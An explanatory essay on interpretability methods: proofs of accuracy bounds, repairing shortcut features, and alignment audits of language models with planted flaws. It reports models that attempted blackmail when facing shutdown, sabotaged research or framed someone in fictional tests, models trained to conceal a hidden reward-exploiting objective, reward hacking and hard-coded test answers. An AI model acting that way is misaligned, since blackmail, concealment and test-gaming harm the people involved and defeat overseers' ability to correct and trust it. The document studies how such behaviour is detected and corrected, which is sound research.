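The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layer, the non-linear kind of layer that makes up much of a language model. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied an MLP layer in a network that adds on a 59-hour clock, much like the 113-hour one that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it does the calculation. Yip and colleagues found that it estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of rectangles,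 one from each neuron.

This explanation made it possible to prove an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is useless, the limit was 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the speed of the clock. The true error was far lower, at 0.03 to 0.05. The proof also covers only this one calculation, not the whole network's accuracy.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues used proofs to settle the disagreement. They proposed an explanation that draws on parts of both. A proof based on it ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. A proof based on one of the earlier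 explanations guaranteed 0% for every network.

A bound of zero can have several causes. Wu and colleagues found by inspection that their explanation didn't fit 45 of the networks, and the reported averages imply that these all got a bound of about zero. There, the low bound correctly reflected a gap in the explanation. But the earlier explanation that always got zero contained correct observations about the networks, which were too incomplete to support a proof. A researcher might also get zero by turning a good explanation into a proof clumsily. A high bound is therefore strong evidence that an explanation is right and nearly complete, while a low one is weak evidence against it.

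Interventions had been less informative here. They had supported that earlier explanation, but Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the explanation couldn't fit and got results in the same direction.

All these networks have a single layer and do jobs that a few lines of ordinary code could do perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, rate compact proofs highly as a way to judge explanations, but say that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. In March 2025, Gross was advising a project on proofs for language models and couldn't yet say whether checking such a proof would take less computation than running the model on its whole dataset. He told Filan that he didn't expect useful proofs about large models as companies deploy them, but thought they might be possible for very high-stakes uses if developers were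 willing to retrain the model until it matched its explanation more closely.

### What happens to the guarantee when the inputs change

A bound on accuracy holds for a particular distribution of cases, where a case is an input together with its right answer. How much of the bound survives on new cases depends on how different they are. One measure of this is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of cases. If a model's accuracy is at least $b$ on $\mathcal{D}$, then on a new distribution $\mathcal{D}'$

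$$\text{accuracy on } \mathcal{D}' \;\ge\; b - \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}').$$

This is because the set of cases the model gets right has probability at least $b$ under $\mathcal{D}$, and by definition its probability under $\mathcal{D}'$ can't be lower by more than the distance between the two distributions.

Suppose a model has a proven accuracy of at least 95% and the new distribution is at a distance of 0.3 from the old one. The guarantee then falls to 65%. The accuracy would be that low if the model failed on 5% of the old cases and the change moved another 30% of the probability onto cases like those. If all the new cases came from the failing 5%, the distance would be 0.95 and the guarantee would be zero.

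The marker classifier from the invented hospitals shows that the formula can be exact. Each hospital has 1,000 films:

| Kind of film | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with marker | 95 | 50 |
| Positive, without marker | 5 | 50 |
| Negative, with marker | 45 | 450 |
| Negative, without marker | 855 | 450 |

Two kinds of film are more common at hospital A than at hospital B, one by 45 films in 1,000 and the other by 405. Together that is 450 in 1,000, so the distance is 0.45. Subtracting 0.45 from the classifier's 95% accuracy at hospital A leaves 50%, which is exactly its accuracy at hospital B.

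This calculation needs only four counts from each hospital because the engineers know that the classifier ignores everything but the marker. If they had to compare whole images, two hospitals with different scanners might never produce the same image, so the distance would be close to 1 and the guarantee would be worthless. A correct explanation can therefore strengthen a guarantee by showing which differences between the hospitals can affect the output. The engineers still have to get the four counts from hospital B, which requires its patients' diagnoses.

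Gross and colleagues handle new distributions differently. Their proofs divide the sequences into groups and bound the accuracy in each, so a user who expects different inputs can reweight the groups. The resulting bound may be much lower. Someone who only needed the largest of four numbers below 7 would be using the network where its copying is least reliable, and couldn't rely on the average of 99.92%. The proof would still cover every sequence the network can receive, whereas nobody can list every chest X-ray a hospital might take, with the right diagnosis for each.

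### Choosing what to prove

A proof guarantees only the property that somebody wrote down. The engineers could prove that the marker classifier follows its rule on every possible film, but that would be no reason to use it. Someone still has to decide whether the proved property is the one that matters, just as someone has to decide whether a mechanism is acceptable.

Even when the property is the right one to check, a proof isn't always the best way to check it. Testing one of the networks that find the largest of four numbers on 10,000 random sequences would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A proved bound of 95.3% is much less precise, because it allows almost 790,000 failures when an average network makes about 13,000.

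The case for proofs is stronger when a rare failure would be a disaster. Random tests are unlikely to find a failure that happens on one input in a billion, but a proof that no input in some group causes a failure would rule it out in that group. A 95% bound on average accuracy wouldn't rule it out. Gross thinks the same methods can also prove statements about every input in a group, although the bounds may be much worse.

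Proofs could also help check the explanations that automated interpretability produces. In the slides for the talk *Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute, 2024), Gross asks whether people could trust an automated system to find explanations if very capable AI arrived tomorrow. An AI rewarded for explanations that people like might learn to write merely plausible ones. If it had to supply a short proof of a tight bound instead, a separate program could check the proof, and a false explanation would get a poor score.

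The most serious objection is that nobody can write down the property they want from a general-purpose AI. "Outputs the largest number" has an exact definition, but "gives good medical advice" and "doesn't deceive the user" don't. Filan raised this objection with Gross, who gave two replies.

Proving a modest property can rule out a lot. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". This also proves that an attacker can't run arbitrary code in the browser, because such code could print a document. The argument depends on the word "never". A browser that almost never prints without a click might still be open to attack, so a bound on average behavior wouldn't give the same guarantee.

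Gross's other reply was to start with a crude substitute for safety, such as a second model's judgment that an output looks safe. Researchers would prove that the first model's outputs pass this test on a very broad range of inputs. They would then read the proof to see whether the outputs pass because they really are safe, since passing alone wouldn't show that. This could work if the proof were short enough to understand. But Filan said that getting such a proof for a large model now seemed the harder problem, and that this was grounds for pessimism. Gross agreed.

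In high-stakes settings that need guarantees, Gross would rather prove things about what an AI produces than about the AI itself. A language model could write an ordinary program for a critical task, and a proof checker could confirm that the program meets its specification. Nobody would then need to understand the language model. Filan objected that people still fly planes and direct air traffic, apparently because it is hard to write a program that does those jobs as well. The approach also works only where someone can state the requirement. Engineers could require that a ventilator's software never exceed a set pressure, but they can't write a similar rule for recognizing pneumonia, which is why hospitals turned to trained models for that task.

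## Correcting a bad mechanism and checking the correction

Engineers who find that a model relies on something it shouldn't can reject the model or try to repair it. If they repair it, the explanation that exposed the flaw may no longer hold, because it describes the model before the repair. They need new evidence about how the repaired model works and what it will do on new inputs.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

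Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe a repair procedure called SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tried it on a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, that decides from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every training example right by recognizing gender.

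SHIFT uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features. For an activation $x$,

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Only a few features are active on any one input, which tends to make them easier to interpret than individual neurons. The procedure has four steps:

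1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance depends on each feature, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. Read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, see which words it makes more likely, and decide whether it has anything to do with the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
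3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier a little more on the original biographies.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a perfect classifier's answers would match the person's gender half the time.

| Classifier | Right about profession | Answer matches gender | Right in the worst group |
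|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The fourth row shows the result of removing the 55 features that contributed most to gender-based answers on the balanced biographies. People reading the features did at least as well without the labels from those biographies.

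Because the groups are equal in size, the first two columns also show where the repair reduced accuracy. The original classifier was right about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of female professors and male nurses. Removing the features changed these figures to about 92% and 84%. Anyone who tested the repaired classifier only on people like those in the training data would have concluded that the repair had made it worse.

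SHIFT doesn't require labeled examples that separate profession from gender, but Marks and colleagues needed such examples to check whether it had worked. They had also chosen the shortcut themselves, so they knew what an irrelevant feature might look like. Their autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, which could still contain some information about gender.

Several later papers use the idea mainly to test autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, automated it and applied it, along with other tests, to more than 200 of them. A program picks the features most closely tied to an unwanted attribute, removes them and measures how much the classifier improves. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the score as a share of the possible improvement:

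$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

With the figures above, removing the 55 features would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with better results on the usual training measures weren't reliably better on practical tests like this one. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a training method that beat the standard one on this test for Pythia-160M, a slightly larger model.

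The automated version of SHIFT leaves out the most interesting part of the method, where a person reading features might notice a shortcut nobody had suspected. Someone has to name the unwanted attribute and supply labels for it, so a high score isn't evidence that a person would notice such a shortcut.

### Shortcuts that take over

A model may rely on several shortcuts, and removing one can make it behave worse where another misleads it. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a dataset called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car in the center, a background and another object on the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. For example, a fire hydrant usually appeared beside a city car.

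One way to remove the object shortcut is to resample the training images so that the object no longer predicts the type of car. This table gives the accuracy implied by the reported results:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Object shortcut corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Only the object misleads | 86.6% | 95.6% |
| Only the background misleads | 82.2% | 32.9% |
| Both mislead | 28.8% | 30.7% |

An engineer who checked only the first row would think the correction had worked. Three other methods that used labels only for the object also made the background problem worse, though by less. The effect was smaller on ordinary photographs. Training a network on restyled pictures to make it rely less on texture slightly increased its tendency to classify an image as a carton after a watermark was added.

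Li and colleagues interpret such results as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that accuracy can also fall when that reliance hasn't increased. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence in an X-ray, giving the lung sign a weight of 2, the side marker 3 and the patient's posture 1.5. For one sick patient, the lungs and posture indicate disease but the marker indicates no disease. The total is $2 + 1.5 - 3 = 0.5$, so the classifier correctly reports disease. If engineers then make it ignore posture, the total becomes $2 - 3 = -1$ and the classifier misses the disease. The marker's weight is still 3, but posture no longer partly offsets it.

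In a simplified linear model, Alavi proves that removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst group, although it can lower accuracy in others. For a sick patient with both a misleading marker and a misleading posture, the total would rise from −2.5 to −1. The same pattern appeared in bird photographs with two planted shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Correcting only the watermark raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 85.8%, but lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Correcting both raised accuracy in the worst group to 98.2%.

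Losing the object's support may not fully explain the UrbanCars result. If the object had only stopped counting, accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds should have been between 28.8% and 82.2%. It was near the bottom of that range, so the classifier may also have come to rely more on the background, or less on the car. Comparing how much the same background edits change the classifier's score before and after the correction would help separate these explanations.

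A correction can improve worst-case accuracy and still not be worthwhile. In the UrbanCars training data, both cues were misleading in 0.25% of images, and only the background was misleading in 4.75%. If a hospital's patients were divided in these proportions, the correction would slightly help a tiny group and badly hurt one 19 times as large.

Li and colleagues propose training a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combining the layers' outputs. With this method, accuracy on UrbanCars fell by no more than 5.9 points when one or both cues were misleading. But the method requires engineers to know each kind of shortcut beforehand. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly criticizes tests of corrections in general for mostly confirming that a model avoids shortcuts already identified.

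### Training a language model out of blackmail

Nobody has a short list of the features that cause a large language model's bad behavior, so developers usually correct the behavior with more training. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes attempted blackmail in fictional tests. In a typical test, a model working as a company's agent encounters information that engineers plan to shut it down, along with compromising information about one of them.

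Anthropic's first remedy was to train on scenarios much like the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared this with alternatives, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads.

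| Added training data | Size | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. For instance, a power company's security engineer asks whether to let automated defenses act without human approval more often. This dataset worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, though it was about one twenty-eighth the size.

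The difference was bigger on a separate automated assessment of many other kinds of misconduct. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

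The researchers think the advice worked because it taught the model reasons as well as correct actions. As evidence, they point to the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to think and behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%. But the largest set of test-like scenarios also contained ethical reasoning, and it didn't help on the separate assessment, so how much the training data differs from the test also seems to matter.

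They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

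This approach followed from a theory about the cause. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats in which it used no tools. The researchers suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The theory fits the results, but the evidence for it is behavioral. Nobody identified the internal steps that led to blackmail or showed that training had changed them.

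### The same fine-tuning with different results

Training a model on documents before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from the fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats that expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

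An engineer could not have predicted this difference from the fine-tuning data alone, just as nobody could tell from the biographies whether a classifier had learned gender or profession. The extra stage, called midtraining, is meant to settle in advance what the model learns from its examples by giving it the intended reason for them.

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining combined with fine-tuning on blackmail and related misconduct. Misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, on examples with written-out reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. But with much more fine-tuning, the second model's rate came close to zero with or without midtraining. The first model reinterpreted a safety rule as a reason to do harm 20% of the time after training on documents that only stated the rules, 12% after documents with more detailed rules,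 and 2% after documents that explained the values behind the rules.

The effect can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or choose the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies picked the same crew. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

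The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favor the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still stated the charter's rules correctly and expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as before. Its plausible description of its own values no longer matched its choices.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. With midtraining on documents about the charter, the model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without those documents. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. Most of these experiments used a single training run in an artificial setting, and AI companies may have better methods. Results elsewhere are mixed. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling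 positive traits* reports that training on documents and then example chats gave Gemini 3 Flash traits that held up in unfamiliar situations, though much of the effect came from the chats. Baines and colleagues cite OpenAI research from March 2026 in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after reasoning training.

### Testing the corrected model

The intervention used to correct a model can't also confirm that the correction worked. Once SHIFT has set 55 features to zero, those features have no effect, but information about gender could still reach the answer by another route. A better test would be to change the input. The engineers could replace "she" with "he" and change the first name in a nurse's biography, then see whether the classifier's score for "nurse" changes. For the blackmail tests, they could give the AI in the scenario another name and check whether the corrected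 model still behaves well.

People checking a correction should measure changes in the model's score as well as in its final answer. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with eight planted shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, counting changed answers revealed none of the shortcuts, while measuring the score revealed all eight.

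To look for a substitute, engineers can repeat their original search on the corrected model and compare its sensitivity to every other cue they know about. They also need separate results for each combination of misleading cues, since an average could have hidden the damage in UrbanCars. This soon becomes difficult, because eight cues that can each help or mislead make 256 combinations. If the correction involved training on edited images, engineers should also inspect a sample of the edits. In one of Alavi's tests with bird photographs, 5% of the edits replaced the bird but kept the old label, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

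Finally, the corrected model must improve on tests that played no part in the correction. Leaving a test out of the training data isn't enough if developers use its results to choose between corrections. Suppose they try 20 corrections that all leave the true rate of misbehavior at 15%, and they run each corrected model on 100 scenarios. The best of the 20 will typically misbehave in only 8 or 9 scenarios, by luck. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and compared them on the three tests, so a low rate of misbehavior on those tests is weaker evidence that the correction worked than the same rate on a fresh test. They also generated the advice data from a summary of the behavior that worried them, which makes the data less independent of the tests than its format suggests.

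Alavi offers a certificate that bounds a corrected model's errors. It requires labeled data and checked edits that were held out from the search for shortcuts. It covers only the kinds of edit that the engineers tested, so a shortcut outside that set could still cause any number of errors.

Developers also need to run these tests after the final stage of training, since a few conflicting examples can undo an earlier correction. If they use a model's failures on a reserved test to improve the model, that test has become part of the correction, and they need another one for the next version.

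## Auditing language models with planted flaws

Developers can reserve tests only for flaws they have thought of. An alignment audit looks more broadly for unwanted goals or behaviors in a model, with or without access to its internals. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. To judge which is more likely, people need to know how often audits find flaws that are present.

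Researchers measure this with auditing games, which are similar to the tests that planted tags and stripes for X-ray classifiers. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers call the flawed model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other species.

### A model trained to hide its objective

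Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting systematic mistakes in reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate an answer. If a reward model overrated recipes that contain chocolate, for example, the flawed model would add chocolate to dishes where it doesn't belong. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a public copy for others to practice on (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

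*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original model and three found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams identified it by looking at which sparse-autoencoder features were active inside the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues also introduced a method that needs no access to internals, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned to conceal information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing in another role.

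Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. More games would narrow that range, but people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes AI agents that can start afresh each time. An agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Agents often fixated on an early guess, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

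The agents' most important tools were interpretability and a search of the training data, which outside auditors often can't access. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so both success rates may overstate the agents' ability.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A tool that works on one flaw may fail on others. AuditBench, which Sheshadri, Ewart and their colleagues first published in February 2026, has 56 flawed versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They cover 14 behaviors, including flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes its tests only because the expected answers are built in.

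The researchers planted each behavior by training some models on transcripts of an assistant showing it and others on documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess. The milder form gave the model evasive answers to copy, and the stricter form also marked confessions as answers to avoid.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the flawed model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives the average over all 56 models, with 16 runs per model for each tool.

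| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supply the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Push the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

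The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts at once. Without it, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. In two thirds of the runs where text continuation was available without the helper, the agent never used text continuation.

Interpretability tools helped with only some of the models. On models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned their flaw from transcripts and had the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stricter training, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

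One model trained on documents expressed skepticism of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. Sparse autoencoders raised that to 8 of 16 by showing the agent features related to AI governance, which it then asked about. Using plain-text continuation with a helper, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No interpretability tool helped find this flaw. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent investigated that connection.

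Even accurate evidence was sometimes useless to the agent. For the model that hard-coded test answers, sparse autoencoders found features for the format of programming-contest problems. These were close to the flaw, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. Steering models toward honesty did harm because they confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool shows and what an agent finds the tool-to-agent gap. They think it may narrow as agents improve, and the agent here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by the standards of late 2026.

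One interpretability tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers copy activations from the model under audit, insert them into the oracle and ask a question in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried this on models that gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although it had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. It matched or beat the best method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks.

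### One flaw, many ways to train it

In AuditBench, how a model was trained affected the auditing agent's success about as much as which tools the agent had. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with models that were trained on documents and had the milder training against confessing, and on 22.2% with models that were trained on transcripts and had the stricter training. Some flaws may have been easier to find because they were stronger.

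Szablewski and colleagues gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in seven ways and controlled for its strength by adjusting the training until the versions showed it about equally often. Six of the methods added a new stage of training to a finished model. The seventh altered the data in one of the original training stages, which is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident.

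Some versions of a quirk were still much harder for interpretability tools to find than others. The seventh method usually produced one of the two hardest versions to find, both for activation oracles and for steering. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training doesn't explain the variation.

The researchers then trained new models on answers written by the flawed ones. These students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers did, but activation oracles identified it only 16.3% of the time, down from 41.1%. When the teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the oracles identified the quirk in their students only 5.6% of the time. This may be because quirks are easier to read when a model has learned them from unnatural text, whereas the students learned theirs from answers in their teachers' ordinary style.

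Researchers can't correct for this by applying a standard discount to results on planted flaws, because the pattern isn't regular enough. For example, mixing unrelated text into the training data should make a quirk harder to find, but in eight comparisons using activation oracles, it clearly did so in only two. The quirk was clearly easier to find in two others and about as hard to find in the remaining four.

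The strongest results also generally required comparing the flawed model with the original. Someone auditing a new model for a flaw that nobody planted usually has no otherwise similar version without the flaw.

Planting a flaw can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined two of the cake-baking models, each of which showed the quirk about 71% of the time. One chatted normally, but training had damaged the other so much that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Using the logit lens, which translates an activation into the words it points toward, they found words related to the quirk more often in the undamaged model.

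Across 19 models with these quirks, the logit lens's success correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and chat quality (0.61). The models also differed in their training methods and quirks, so the damage may not explain these correlations. But a team that tests a tool only on damaged models could wrongly conclude that it won't work on undamaged ones.

### What the auditor has been told

An audit's setup can change its result even when the audited model stays the same. In Petri, one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates the user and any software tools, while the audited model responds. Other models then score the transcript from 1 to 10 for the behavior of interest.

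In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied the background material they gave the auditor. They tested four pairs of auditor and target models on coding tasks, usually with 20 conversations per condition. They looked for behaviors including reward hacking, here meaning the use of an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task.

When the auditor could draw on a real codebase, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs were already near the bottom of the scale. When the auditor had transcripts of the target model taking a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

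Giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark produced most of the increase seen with the transcripts. The auditor had therefore probably learned from the transcripts mainly what kind of situation to set up, rather than the target's weaknesses. Neither the codebase nor the transcripts had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) also gave auditors real codebases, system prompts and tool definitions. Their measure of how well the audits passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. When Slater and colleagues used that team's materials in their own setup, however, reward hacking scores fell in three of four pairs.

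A low score for bad behavior in an automated audit may mean that the model behaves well or that the auditor designed a poor test. A company that measures how many planted flaws its auditor catches has to measure again if it changes the auditor's instructions.

### Behavior that nobody planted

Testing a tool on natural behavior is difficult because nobody knows the true cause in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) avoid this problem by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when part of the prompt changes. They check the prediction by running the changed prompt.

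A user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. Given the numbers 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma described the range wrongly, typically as 2 to 9. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When researchers renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Gemma had been relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

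The researchers collected 1,294 proposed edits of this kind for Gemma. About half had changed how often a behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and the rest had changed it by 15 points or fewer. A second language model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would matter. In some conditions it could also use an interpretability tool on Gemma's activations. The table gives the area under the curve.

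| Model making the prediction | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With sparse autoencoder | With natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.746 | 0.654 |

None of the tools improved any model's predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and had another model optimize the prompts overnight, but still found no benefit.

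Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why similar tools do better in auditing games. A planted flaw often shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. With randomNum, the names "max" and "min" and the wrong range are already visible. Predicting the behavior requires knowing that the names cause the wrong range, and the tools almost never reported that. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 edits that changed the behavior.

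The study doesn't show that these tools would miss natural flaws in an audit. An auditor asks what is wrong with a model, while the predictor only had to say whether a particular edit would matter. The researchers also barred the tools from changing the model's activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. When people can edit the prompt, they can investigate fully by experiment for only one or two dollars, so they don't need an interpretability tool. They need one for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model silently recognized that it was in a test. Nobody can check the tools' answers to such questions, and their failure on questions that researchers could check is a reason to trust those answers less.

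AuditBench reports an unintended flaw in some of its models, which finished an answer and then went on to write the user's reply. The researchers found it by having a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behavior they hadn't planted. They traced it to a mistake in the data for the stricter training against confession, corrected the data and retrained the models. The flaw was easy to see and appeared in a fifth of the transcripts, so finding it is weak evidence of how well a scan would catch something rare or subtle.

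### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 10% of models like the one under audit have a serious flaw, that the audit finds 60% of such flaws, and that it never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed. The audit catches 60 of them and passes the other 40, along with all 900 sound models. Of the 940 models that pass, 40 are flawed, so a clean audit lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 4.3%.

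If the 60% came from planted flaws and the audit finds only 20% of natural ones, it misses 80 flawed models and passes 980 in all. The chance of a flaw after a clean audit is then about 8.2%, barely lower than before. With $p$ for the prior chance of a flaw and $d$ for the share of flaws the audit finds, the general formula is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

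These numbers are invented, but a drop from 60% to 20% is only a little steeper than the drop Szablewski and colleagues found when they moved activation oracles from teachers to students, even though the students had the same quirks. The audit would have to find about 91% of natural flaws to bring the chance of a flaw down to 1%.

AuditBench's best result, 58%, is the wrong value for $d$, because the agent's task was to identify a planted behavior and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor who listed ten suspicions about every model would also flag sound models.

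A second audit helps only if it can catch flaws the first one missed. Two independent audits that each find 60% of flaws would together miss 16 of the 100 flawed models, which lowers the chance that a model passing both is flawed to about 1.7%. If the second audit misses the same 40 models as the first, the chance stays at 4.3%. Two audits that use the same tool are likely to miss many of the same flaws.

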